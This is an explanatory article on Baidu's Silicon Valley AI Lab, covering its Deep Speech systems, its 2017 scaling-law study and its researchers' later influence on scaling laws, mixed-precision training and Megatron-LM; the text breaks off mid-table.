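# Where the researchers of Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab went, and what they built

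## What was the lab, who worked there, and why did they leave?

Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab, often shortened to SVAIL, was a research laboratory in Sunnyvale, California. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, opened it in 2014, and people were still working under its name in September 2018. The lab is best known for Deep Speech and Deep Speech 2, two programs that turn speech into text. In December 2017 nine researchers at Baidu, some of them from the speech project, published one of the first broad measurements of how neural networks improve as their training data grows. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers.)

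By then many of the speech researchers had left. Over the years the lab's staff moved to NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google, Facebook, Apple and several start-ups, and some worked on the large language models behind today's chatbots. The best known is Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. In a 2025 profile for the newsletter Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz wrote that Amodei's early work at Baidu contributed to the idea that neural networks improve predictably as they get bigger and are given more data and computing power.

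### A speech lab built around fast computers

Andrew Ng joined Baidu in May 2014 as chief scientist, in charge of the new lab and two others in Beijing. He had taught computer science at Stanford and helped set up Google Brain, Google's project on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). Reports of his budget differ. Kantrowitz puts it at $100 million. The San Jose Mercury News, in *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014), reported that Baidu planned to invest $300 million to expand the lab, with up to 200 employees. MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) gives the same $300 million, but spread over five years and shared with a development office on the same floor. Both figures could be right, because the larger one was a planned sum that covered more than research.

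Adam Coates became the lab's director. He had worked with Ng since 2002, when Ng needed help with remote-controlled helicopters and Coates, then a Stanford student, knew how to build and fly them. In 2013 Coates led a Stanford team that roughly matched a famous Google Brain network for about $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost. Google had used 1,000 computers, while the Stanford team used off-the-shelf NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations.

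So the lab hired people who knew how to make such chips run fast. Bryan Catanzaro came from NVIDIA. He says in TWIML's *Bryan Catanzaro* that his work there culminated in cuDNN, a library of fast routines for neural networks. Greg Diamos, a specialist in computer systems, had also worked at NVIDIA. Coates told the conference organiser RE-WORK in early 2016 that a high-performance computing team built the systems the deep-learning team used to train its networks.

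Amodei fitted neither team. His Princeton doctorate was on the retina, and he was studying proteins in tumours at Stanford. The group did not know what to do with his application, Diamos told Kantrowitz. After reading some of Amodei's code from Stanford, Diamos decided that he had to be an exceptionally good programmer and urged the others to hire him. Amodei started in November 2014.

### One network from sound to text

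Speech recognisers of the time were chains of separate parts. One part cleaned up the sound, another matched it to phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), and a dictionary turned phonemes into words. Specialists tuned each part by hand. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) replaced most of the chain with a single network that took in sound and output letters.

The input is a spectrogram, a record of how much power the sound has at each frequency in each short slice of time. For every slice, the network gives a probability to each letter, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no new letter. One of its five layers is recurrent, so its result for one slice feeds into its result for the next. That layer runs both forwards and backwards through the recording, so each prediction can use the sound before and after it.

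Training such a network raises an awkward problem. A transcript gives the words in a recording but not the moment at which each letter occurs. The lab used an existing solution, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up the probabilities of every possible timing. Under CTC, a sequence such as c, c, blank, a, t, t counts as "cat": repeated letters merge and blanks drop out. For a recording *x* with transcript *y*, the quantity that training tries to make small is

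$$L(x,y) = -\log \sum_{\ell \in \mathrm{Align}(x,y)} \; \prod_t p(\ell_t \mid x)$$

where each ℓ is one way of spreading the letters of *y* over the time slices, and the product multiplies the network's probabilities slice by slice. Training lowers this number by changing the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Their count is the model's size.

On its own, the network spelled words as they sounded, writing "bostin" for "Boston" and "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". A separate language model, at the time a table of how often short sequences of words occur in a large body of text, corrected most of these errors. The team also recorded 5,000 hours of people reading aloud and mixed in noise from public videos. During the recordings, it played loud noise through the readers' headphones, because people change their pitch and inflection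 when they talk over noise.

The usual measure is word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Deep Speech had a rate of 16.0% on a standard test of telephone conversations, the best published result at the time. On a test of noisy speech its rate was 19.1%, compared with 30.5% for the best commercial system, though Hannun's team had built that test.

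A year later, on December 10, 2015, Baidu announced Deep Speech 2 in a press release carried by HPCwire (*Baidu unveils new research results from SVAIL*). *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) kept the basic design and made nearly everything bigger. The best English model had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and 100 million parameters, and was trained on 11,940 hours of speech. A Mandarin version needed little redesign. The team replaced the alphabet with about 6,000 output characters and let the network learn the tones, which some older systems modelled explicitly. On an internal English test, the word error rate fell from 24.0% for the first system to 13.6%.

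The team also compared the system with people. They paid two online workers to transcribe each clip and kept the better attempt. Deep Speech 2 beat the workers on three of four tests that used recordings of people reading aloud. On clips recorded in real buses, cafés and streets, it got 21.8% of words wrong, compared with 11.8% for the workers, so it matched human transcribers mainly on clean recordings.

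Deep Speech 2 lists its 34 authors alphabetically, which has probably misled some readers into thinking that Amodei, whose name comes first, led the work. A biography on NVIDIA's website describes Awni Hannun, first author of the 2014 Deep Speech paper, as a technical leader of both systems.

### Training on many GPUs at once

Each full training run of Deep Speech 2 required tens of billions of billions of calculations, which took three to six weeks on one GPU. The lab cut this to three to five days by using 8 or 16 GPUs. At four days per run, a researcher can try about ninety ideas one after another in a year, compared with about a dozen when each run takes a month.

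The method is data parallelism. Every GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes its own share of the recordings, typically 64 out of a batch of 512. It then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Every GPU needs the sum of all the gradients before it updates its copy of the network. An operation called all-reduce adds them up and sends the total to every GPU.

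A simple way would be to send everything to one machine, which then becomes a bottleneck. The lab wrote its own version of an older method, ring all-reduce. Picture eight GPUs in a circle, each with its gradient cut into eight pieces:

1. Each GPU sends one piece to its right-hand neighbour and adds the piece that arrives from the left to its own copy.
2. After seven such steps, each GPU holds one piece that contains the finished sum from all eight.
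3. The GPUs pass the finished pieces round the circle, now without adding, and after seven more steps everyone has all of them.

With *N* GPUs, each one sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of the gradient. That stays below 2 however many GPUs join, which is the attraction of the ring. (The number of steps does grow, so very large rings have delays of their own.)

Amodei and colleagues timed their version of all-reduce against the one in OpenMPI, a standard software library. Over one pass through the English data on eight GPUs, theirs took about 41 minutes instead of more than 13 hours. Much of the advantage came from not copying data through the computer's main processor. The advantage shrank as communication between separate machines came to dominate, and at 128 GPUs the lab's version was not quite four times as fast. On the 8 or 16 GPUs that the lab used for its own runs, it made training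 as a whole 2.5 times faster.

The team also moved the CTC calculation onto the GPUs, which saved 95 minutes per pass through the English training data. Baidu released that code in early 2016 as Warp-CTC, the lab's first open-source software.

### Two papers, two groups

The author lists show that "the Baidu team" was two groups with a small overlap.

Amodei and colleagues had noticed in passing that their error rate fell as a power law when they added data, meaning that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always multiplied the error by a fixed factor. For error *E* and amount of data *D*, the formula is *E* = *a* × *D*^(−*b*), where a larger exponent *b* means the error falls faster. If *b* is one half, four times the data halves the error. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues looked for such curves in four fields, including speech.

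That study (hereafter "the 2017 scaling study") has nine authors. Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos also co-wrote Deep Speech 2, but Mostofa Patwary did not. Amodei, Catanzaro, Hannun and Erich Elsen are not listed as authors of the scaling study.

The scaling study lists a Heewoo Jun and Deep Speech 2 lists a "Billy Jun", but neither the papers nor the computer-science bibliography dblp shows whether they are the same person. dblp has separate entries for the two names. Heewoo Jun's papers there begin in 2017, at Baidu, while Billy Jun's entry includes the 2016 conference version of Deep Speech 2. These records would fit either one person who changed from a nickname to a given name or two people with a common Korean surname.

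The table follows eight people. Where no biography gives dates, the years come from the person's Baidu papers. "Unconfirmed" means the person may have left the last job listed in the row. For example, Awni Hannun's own page listed him at Apple in May 2024, and his profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still had the label "apple" in June 2026, but people forget to update such labels.

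| Person | At the lab | Work there | Next employers | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | November 2014 to 2015 | Deep Speech 2 | Google Brain; OpenAI (2016–2020); Anthropic | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Bryan Catanzaro | 2014 to at least 2015 | Both Deep Speech systems | NVIDIA | Vice president at NVIDIA, as of January 2026 |
| Awni Hannun | 2014–2016 | Technical leader of both Deep Speech systems | Facebook AI Research; Zoom; Apple | Unconfirmed; research scientist at Apple in May 2024 |
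| Greg Diamos | 2014 to at least 2017 | Both Deep Speech systems; 2017 scaling study | Start-ups, among them Lamini | Unconfirmed |
| Sharan Narang | 2015 to at least 2017 | Deep Speech 2; 2017 scaling study | Google; Meta | Unconfirmed |
| Erich Elsen | 2014 to at least 2015 | Both Deep Speech systems | Google; DeepMind; the start-up Adept | Unconfirmed |
| Heewoo Jun | 2017, or from 2015 if "Billy Jun" | 2017 scaling study; speech recognition | OpenAI | Unconfirmed; OpenAI papers up to 2023 |
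| Mostofa Patwary | 2017 | 2017 scaling study | NVIDIA | Unconfirmed |

Other alumni include Tony Han (Han Xu), who runs the self-driving company WeRide, and Wu Shuang, a chief engineer for autonomous driving at NVIDIA. Both appear in Cheng Yanjing's history of the lab's quarrels, *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* ("What did Anthropic's founder actually go through at Baidu?") (成, 2026).

### The break-up

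According to Kantrowitz, as the lab's work grew more valuable, people inside Baidu fought over control of its technology, know-how and resources. He writes that "meddling from powerbrokers in China" then set off an exodus, and the lab fell apart. He names no one on the Chinese side, and Ng declined to comment.

Cheng, writing for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, gives a much more detailed account and places the blame elsewhere. In Cheng's account, a reorganisation in 2014 left Baidu with two rival AI groups. Ng's highly paid lab had the more advanced method but could not get good data from the search business. A speech team in Beijing under Jia Lei had recordings from real users and a simpler, more robust system. Jia's team narrowly beat Ng's in an internal test. According to talk inside the company, Ng then complained to senior management that something was wrong with the Beijing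 team's data. Baidu put the Beijing team under Ng, and Jia left to start a robotics company.

The two accounts overlap more than they first appear to, because a contest over which office supplies Baidu's speech recognition is a turf battle, and it gave the Beijing office a strong reason to interfere. They disagree about who wronged whom, and each writer seems to have listened mostly to one side. Kantrowitz quotes Amodei and Diamos. Cheng relies on unnamed people around Baidu and relays the complaint about data only as rumour. He also says Amodei worked on the first Deep Speech, although Amodei joined a month before that paper came out and is not among its 11 authors. Cheng writes that Deep Speech never replaced Baidu's older system on a large scale, which is compatible with Coates's earlier claim that the Mandarin version was ready for large-scale use.

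Neither story explains every departure. Amodei left for Google in 2015. Hannun left in 2016 and finished a doctorate at Stanford under Ng. Ng resigned in March 2017, and Baidu replaced him with Wang Haifeng, who came from the Beijing camp in Cheng's account. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Plan for Artificial Intelligence without Andrew Ng* (2017) lists exits elsewhere in the company around the same time, including the former head of its Big Data Lab, who went to the rival Tencent, and the former head of its self-driving unit. Some outsiders concluded that Baidu as a whole could not keep its best people. Coates had left by September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Baidu loses the director of its Silicon Valley AI lab* (2017). Every large technology company was bidding for researchers like these at the time.

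The lab still existed in 2018. Cheng writes that Baidu folded it into its self-driving and other departments within months of Ng's exit, which is too early, at least for the lab as a whole. The scaling study came out in December 2017, nine months after Ng left. In January 2018, when Baidu announced two new research labs, Hersey (2018) reported for the news site TechNode that the Silicon Valley lab was one of the three existing ones. O'Reilly's *Joel Hestness* (2018), a speaker's biography for a conference that September, lists the scaling study's first author as still at SVAIL and due to talk about Deep Speech 3. Baidu may well have moved some teams out in 2017, but it is unclear when it finally dropped the lab's name.

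## Did the lab's scaling results reach OpenAI, Google and Meta?

The lab's measurements reached OpenAI, whose researchers cited the 2017 scaling study when they published GPT-2 in 2019 and again in their own scaling papers in 2020. Former Baidu researchers also helped build Google's and Meta's language models, but there is little evidence that they brought the lab's measurements with them.

### From one plot to fifty years of GPU time

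The lab's earliest scaling results appear in a short passage of the Deep Speech 2 paper. Amodei and colleagues trained a 68-million-parameter network on random samples of their English recordings. After each training run, they measured the word error rate on two sets of recordings they had kept out of training.

| Hours of training audio | Word error rate, ordinary recordings | Word error rate, noisy recordings |
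|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 2,400 | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| 6,000 | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei's team found a power law in which ten times as much data meant about 40% fewer errors. On ordinary recordings, going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut errors by 39%, but going from 120 to 1,200 hours cut them by 53%, so the proportional gain shrank a little as the data grew. The network may have been too small for the larger samples. Hestness and colleagues later saw small speech networks stop improving, one with 1.7 million parameters at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860. When Amodei's team kept the data fixed and enlarged the network from 18 to 100 million parameters, the error rate on ordinary recordings fell from 10.6% to 7.8%.

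In *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a podcast from the cloud-software company Nutanix, Greg Diamos describes how this became a research project. Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the lab, had retrained the speech system many times with different settings. One of his plots showed accuracy rising in a very regular way with the amount of data and the size of the model. After the speech project succeeded, Diamos took over a group of about 40 researchers, who spent roughly a year trying without success to make the pattern fail in other fields. The result was the 2017 scaling study, although Engel is not one of its nine authors.

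Hestness and colleagues shuffled each training set and cut it into shards of increasing size, starting at around 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling each time. On the smallest shard, they searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on held-out examples. For each larger shard, they estimated how much bigger the network should be, trained a range of candidates and kept the best. A line through the best results shows how low an error a well-chosen network can reach with each amount of data. The team did this for translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time.

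All four fields gave power laws. In the formula *E* = *a* × *D*^(−*b*), theorists had mostly predicted an exponent *b* of 0.5 or 1. The measured exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35 (Hestness and colleagues write them with a minus sign). The difference matters a great deal in practice. Suppose someone wants to halve the error and asks by what factor *k* the data must grow. Then

$$a\,(kD)^{-b} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,D^{-b} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = 2^{1/b}$$

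The measured exponents demand more data than the theoretical ones, sometimes vastly more:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Loss | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
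| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.07 | 20,000 times |

"Loss" here is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so halving the loss does not necessarily halve the number of mistakes. The last figure is a long extrapolation, since the shards for word prediction only ran from 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word collection, a 400-fold range.

The team's most surprising result was that better designs shifted the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent for predicting words (0.066 and 0.070). For speech, the Deep Speech 2 design and a rival both had exponents of about 0.30. If that holds generally, a better design gives a one-off percentage gain but doesn't change the gain from each further doubling of the data.

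One weakness of the method is that it made a straight line more likely. When a result on a large shard rose above the line, the team took this as a sign of bad settings and searched harder for good ones, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the best possible network. They also compared only a few designs, none of them the Transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. Researchers are still studying what changes the slope, for example in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026).

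### Amodei and Jun at OpenAI

Amodei stayed at Google Brain for less than a year, then joined OpenAI, which introduced him as a lead author of Deep Speech 2. He became a research director and worked on GPT-2, and the company then gave his GPT-3 project 50–60% of its computing power, according to Big Technology. He told the newsletter that the speech results "had a big impact on me, because I saw these very smooth trends".

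Two years earlier, in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a conversation published by an investment firm, Anjney Midha asked Amodei what had made him so confident that scaling would keep working. Amodei said it was GPT-2, in 2019. Given five examples of English sentences with French translations, the model would translate a sixth, though very badly, even though nobody had built it to translate. He mentioned Baidu only as a place where he had worked on speech recognition. The two answers are compatible, because he could have noticed the trend at Baidu and only later become confident that it would continue.

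OpenAI published its own measurements in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.076, and in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. These exponents are small, like those Baidu had found for text. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.

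Kaplan's team added computation as a separate quantity. Someone with a fixed amount of computing time can train a big model briefly or a small one for longer, and the team worked out which split gives the lowest loss. They credit Amodei with guidance throughout the project. Another of the ten authors, Rewon Child, had also worked on speech recognition at Baidu and helped write the fast Transformer code used in the experiments.

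In October 2020 Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video, pictures with captions and mathematics problems. They fitted the loss with

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *x* is the model size or the computation, and *L*∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. The floor matters because it can make progress look finished when it isn't. As their image models came close to it, the loss hardly moved, yet when the team retrained these models to name the objects in pictures, bigger ones continued to make fewer mistakes.

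Heewoo Jun is the only person who co-wrote both Henighan and colleagues' paper and the 2017 scaling study. For the later paper, he worked on the video experiments, the method for compressing images into tokens, and the image and video datasets. Amodei pushed for a broad study of scaling laws. Henighan and colleagues also write that scaling laws partly motivated the work on GPT-3, so the link between this line of research and the model that made OpenAI well known is documented.

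### Narang at Google and Meta, Elsen at DeepMind

Sharan Narang and Yanqi Zhou, two of the scaling study's nine authors, joined Google and co-wrote T5, a 2019 model that treats every language task as turning one text into another. Narang was then second author of the paper on PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. He moved to Meta, where he co-wrote the Llama 2 paper in 2023. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also names him in the very long author list it gives for what is evidently the Llama 3 paper.

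Narang also worked on scaling at Google, co-authoring a 2021 study of how a Transformer's shape affects the way it scales. But Google already had its own evidence that more data helps. A team there published measurements for images in 2017, which Hestness and colleagues cite. The team concluded that accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of data, which Hestness and colleagues found curious.

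At Google, Erich Elsen worked mostly on sparse networks, in which most of the connections are missing and a computer can skip the corresponding calculations. He helped develop RigL, which keeps a network sparse while it trains by periodically removing the weakest connections and adding new ones where the gradient is largest. At DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, he co-wrote the paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. He also co-wrote *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. The paper has 22 authors, and Elsen was not one of the four lead authors. He then left to join Adept, a start-up that built AI agents to operate ordinary software.

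### How much data does a bigger model need?

Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind all found power laws, but they disagreed about how model size and data should grow together. The table shows how much more data each would recommend for a model ten times larger.

| Source | Question | More data for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, word prediction | Which model size best suits this much data? | 28 times |
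| Kaplan and colleagues | How much data prevents overfitting? | 5.5 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | How should one split a fixed amount of computation? | 2.3 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | How should one split a fixed amount of computation? | 10 times |

At Baidu, the best model size for word prediction grew as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so the data had to grow faster than the model. OpenAI found that the data could grow more slowly than the model. The data only had to grow as the model size to the power 0.74 to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training examples. Kaplan and colleagues noted that this contradicted Baidu's 2017 study but did not explain why.

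The gap widens when computation is the limit, because Kaplan's team recommended stopping the training of big models long before they had finished improving. In their results, the compute-optimal model size *N* grows as the computation *C* to the power 0.73, and the data *D* as *C* to the power 0.27. With ten times the computation, the model would grow more than fivefold and the data less than twofold. GPT-3 fits that advice, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. So OpenAI's researchers knew Baidu's result on proportions and did the opposite.

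They also knew that their predictions could not hold for ever. With data growing so slowly, the loss they predicted from computation would eventually fall below the lowest loss that the data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens.

Two years later DeepMind reached a different answer. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split in three ways. In one of them, they fixed the amount of computation, varied the model size and looked for the lowest point of the resulting curve, and repeated this for nine amounts. In another, they fitted a formula for the loss:

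$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is again a floor. The middle term is the price of having too few parameters, and the last is the price of too little data. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and a bigger model leaves less computation for data. The best split is the point where shifting a little computation either way no longer helps:

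$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \quad D \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are equal, model size and data both grow as the square root of the computation. The fit gave exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data, and the other two methods gave almost exactly 0.5 for each.

Hoffmann and colleagues blame much of the disagreement with OpenAI on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Researchers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as training ends. Kaplan's team used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and used the loss at earlier points to estimate what shorter training would achieve. At those points the rate was still too high, so short training looked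 worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

DeepMind then tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, which used the same amount of computation as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. This is strong evidence that Gopher was too big for its data, but weaker evidence for the exact exponents, since the team had only these two large runs to compare.

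The rule of equal growth has lasted. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed DeepMind's data, found the confidence intervals of the formula fit implausibly narrow (0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size) but did not overturn the main result. Amodei was using the square-root rule by 2023, in his conversation with Midha. Joel Hestness, the first author of the 2017 study, moved to Cerebras, a maker of unusually large AI chips, where he co-wrote the paper on Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models from 2023 that follows DeepMind's recipe of about 20 tokens per parameter.

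But companies now often ignore the recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss out of a fixed training budget. A company trains a model once and then pays to run it for every user, so it can make sense to train a small model on far more data than the rule suggests. That doesn't prove the 2017 study right, because Hestness and colleagues asked which model best fits a given set of data, without limiting computation or considering the cost of running the model.

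### Did the idea come from Baidu?

Elsen worked on both Deep Speech 2 and Chinchilla, but the author lists don't show what he brought from one to the other. In the Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues don't cite the 2017 scaling study. They credit Kaplan and colleagues with first showing a predictable relationship between model size and loss over many orders of magnitude. If Baidu's results influenced Chinchilla, they probably did so through OpenAI. Later researchers have sometimes made the connection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites both.

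Citations are better evidence, and OpenAI's papers clearly cite the lab's work. Kaplan and colleagues call the 2017 study and a follow-up by some of the same people "perhaps the closest to ours", and Henighan and colleagues say that research on predictable scaling in modern neural networks began with the 2017 study. This shows that OpenAI's researchers had read the study and took it seriously, but not that it changed what they did.

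The evidence that the lab's results influenced OpenAI comes from people's recollections. Diamos told Nutanix that Amodei "really got it" and went on to put the idea into GPT-2. He said this just after describing the scaling study, which he misdated to 2016. Amodei had left Baidu about two years before the study came out. While there, he could have seen the measurements for Deep Speech 2 and, if it already existed, Engel's plot. His own remark about smooth trends fits this, because he was talking about the speech work. So Diamos may well be right that Baidu's results influenced Amodei, but wrong about which ones. Both men were also speaking years later, when scaling had become famous and they could gain credit for having seen it early.

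Others had found such curves before the lab did. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill, at Microsoft, trained programs on up to a billion words of text to choose between easily confused words. Hestness and colleagues think those results also follow a power law. Theorists had derived power-law learning curves in the early 1990s with methods from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how gases behave in terms of their molecules. Baidu's contribution was to show the pattern in four fields at once, with modern networks and at a cost few others could have afforded in 2017.

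Kaplan, a theoretical physicist from Johns Hopkins University, could have come to the subject without Baidu. His team compares its equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. The team also mentions a group outside OpenAI that had just fitted a similar formula for data and model size together.

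## How did Catanzaro and Patwary help NVIDIA train very large models?

Catanzaro and Patwary moved from Baidu to NVIDIA, where they co-wrote Megatron-LM, software for training language models that are too big for one GPU. It relied on a method of training with 16-bit numbers that NVIDIA had developed with people at the Baidu lab. Groups outside NVIDIA have used Megatron-LM's code for some well-known models. Catanzaro now helps run Nemotron, NVIDIA's own family of language models.

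### From Berkeley to Baidu and back

In 2006, Catanzaro was a graduate student at Berkeley, building machine-learning programs on reconfigurable chips. NVIDIA's chief scientist visited and suggested he try CUDA, the company's new system for writing general-purpose programs for GPUs. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro recalls that he rewrote one piece of his work in about fifteen minutes and that it ran about 200 times faster than his code for an ordinary processor, though that code used only one core.

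In 2008, few people in machine learning cared about using GPUs to train bigger models on more data. When Catanzaro said at a conference dinner that year that he wanted to help people do this, a couple of guests asked why he had come. He also spent years trying to interest NVIDIA. When the company finally took up deep learning, it turned libraries he had written into a product, presumably cuDNN.

Catanzaro joined Baidu in 2014 to learn from people who applied AI to business problems. After about two years, he felt that working for a Chinese company limited what he could do in California. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, asked him to come back and set up an applied research group. One of its projects is DLSS, in which the GPU draws only some of a video game's pixels and a neural network fills in the rest. Catanzaro told Interconnects that AI now produces fifteen of every sixteen pixels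 a gamer sees.

### Training with 16-bit numbers

The lab kept working with NVIDIA after Catanzaro left. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, October 2017) showed how to train large networks mostly in 16-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones. Narang, Diamos and Elsen worked on it at Baidu, and the other eight authors were at NVIDIA. Catanzaro was not an author, but his boss, Jonah Alben, was.

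A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit number, and GPUs of the time could do 16-bit arithmetic two to eight times faster. But the standard 16-bit format cannot hold anything above 65,504, and positive values below 2^(−24), about 0.00000006, generally become zero. Many gradients are that small. For one network that finds objects in pictures, training failed completely without the gradient values between 2^(−27) and 2^(−24).

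The remedy, loss scaling, is to multiply the loss *L* by a constant *S* before computing the gradients. By the chain rule of calculus, every gradient grows by the same factor:

$$\nabla_w (S \cdot L) = S \cdot \nabla_w L$$

Before updating the parameters, the program divides the gradients by *S* in 32 bits. For the object detector, *S* = 8 was enough, because it raises 2^(−27) to 2^(−24). The network then scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% when trained in 32 bits. If *S* is too large, the biggest gradients overflow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the program raises *S* after a run of successful steps. When a gradient overflows, it skips that update and lowers *S*.

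Rounding can also erase an update that is large enough to store. Between 1 and 2, 16-bit numbers are spaced about 0.001 apart. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and each training step should add 0.0001. The sum rounds back to 1 every time, so after 10,000 steps the parameter is still 1 instead of 2.

To prevent this, the program keeps a 32-bit master copy of every parameter, adds the updates to that copy, and then makes a fresh 16-bit version for the next round of calculations. Narang's team tested the idea on the Mandarin version of Deep Speech 2, with about 800 hours of speech. The results matched ordinary training when the program kept the 32-bit copy, but the team reports an 80% relative loss of accuracy without it. The extra copy takes up memory, but total use still falls by roughly half because most of the memory in training goes to intermediate results, which are also in 16 bits.

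In larger speech tests, mixed-precision training led to slightly fewer errors than 32-bit training. The English system got 1.99% of characters wrong instead of 2.20%, and the Mandarin system got 15.01% wrong instead of 15.82%. Narang and colleagues suggest that the lower precision may help a network avoid overfitting. The improvement could also be chance, since three 32-bit runs with the same settings differed noticeably in their translation experiments.

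The method spread quickly. NVIDIA released an extension for PyTorch, the widely used deep-learning software, and *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) notes that PyTorch later built it in. Loss scaling has since become less important. Many people now train in bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which doesn't need loss scaling because it has the same range as 32-bit numbers, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. But bfloat16 gets this range by using even coarser steps between numbers, so the 32-bit copy is still standard for long training runs.

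### Splitting a layer across several GPUs

Data parallelism, as in Deep Speech 2, only works if the whole network fits on one GPU. By 2019 the largest language models no longer fit. Training in mixed precision with Adam, a common training method, takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy and 8 for the two running averages that Adam stores. A model with 8.3 billion parameters therefore needs about 133 gigabytes before counting intermediate results, and NVIDIA's best GPUs at the time had 32.

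*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) got round this by splitting the matrices inside each layer, a method now called tensor parallelism. Catanzaro told Interconnects that when the Transformer appeared in 2017, some other companies claimed that nobody could build such models on NVIDIA's hardware, and that the project began as his attempt to show they were wrong. He chose the name because Megatron was the "biggest and baddest" of the Transformers toy robots.

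Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. One is attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens in the text. The other is a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The block multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *A*, applies a simple function *f* to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix *B*:

$$Y = f(XA), \qquad Z = YB$$

With two GPUs, the calculation goes like this:

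1. Both GPUs receive the whole input *X*.
2. Each takes half the columns of *A* and computes its own half of *Y*.
3. Each takes the matching half of the rows of *B* and multiplies its half of *Y* by them, which gives a partial result of the same shape as *Z*.
4. An all-reduce, as in Deep Speech 2, sums the partial results and gives both GPUs the total.

A small example shows why this works. Let *f* replace negative numbers with zero (Megatron-LM uses a smoother function called GeLU), and take

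$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

On a single GPU, *XA* is (3, −1, −4, 2), so *Y* is (3, 0, 0, 2) and *Z* is (5, 12). Two GPUs would share the work as follows:

| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Columns of *A* | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
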